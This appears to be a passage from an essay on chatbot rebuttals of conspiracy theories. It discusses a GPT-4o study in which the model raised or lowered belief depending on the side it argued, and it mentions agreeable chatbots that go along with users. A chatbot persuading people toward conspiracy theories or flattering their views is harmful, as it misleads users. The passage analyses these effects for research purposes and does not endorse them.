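Users who leave a rebuttal early could cancel out its benefit if they turn to a chatbot that supports the theory. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used the ordinary GPT-4o with undecided people, it lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against a theory and raised it by 11.9 points when it argued for one. Suppose that 100 undecided users are offered a rebuttal and 40 stay to hear it. If about 43 of the other 60 went to a chatbot that argued for the theory just as effectively, the average belief of the whole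 group would not change. That assumption is pessimistic, because most agreeable chatbots go along with the user rather than actively argue for a theory. But a developer who counted only the people who finished the conversation would report a success whether or not the others had moved towards the theory.

A chatbot can also refuse a request without ending the conversation. It can decline to write propaganda or to help find someone's address, explain why in a sentence, and ask what happened to make the user want it. That gives the user a reason to stay, which a bare refusal or a ban does not. Whether people like Rob would answer is unknown. AI companies could find out how often users leave after each kind of reply, but their records would not show which chatbot those users opened next.
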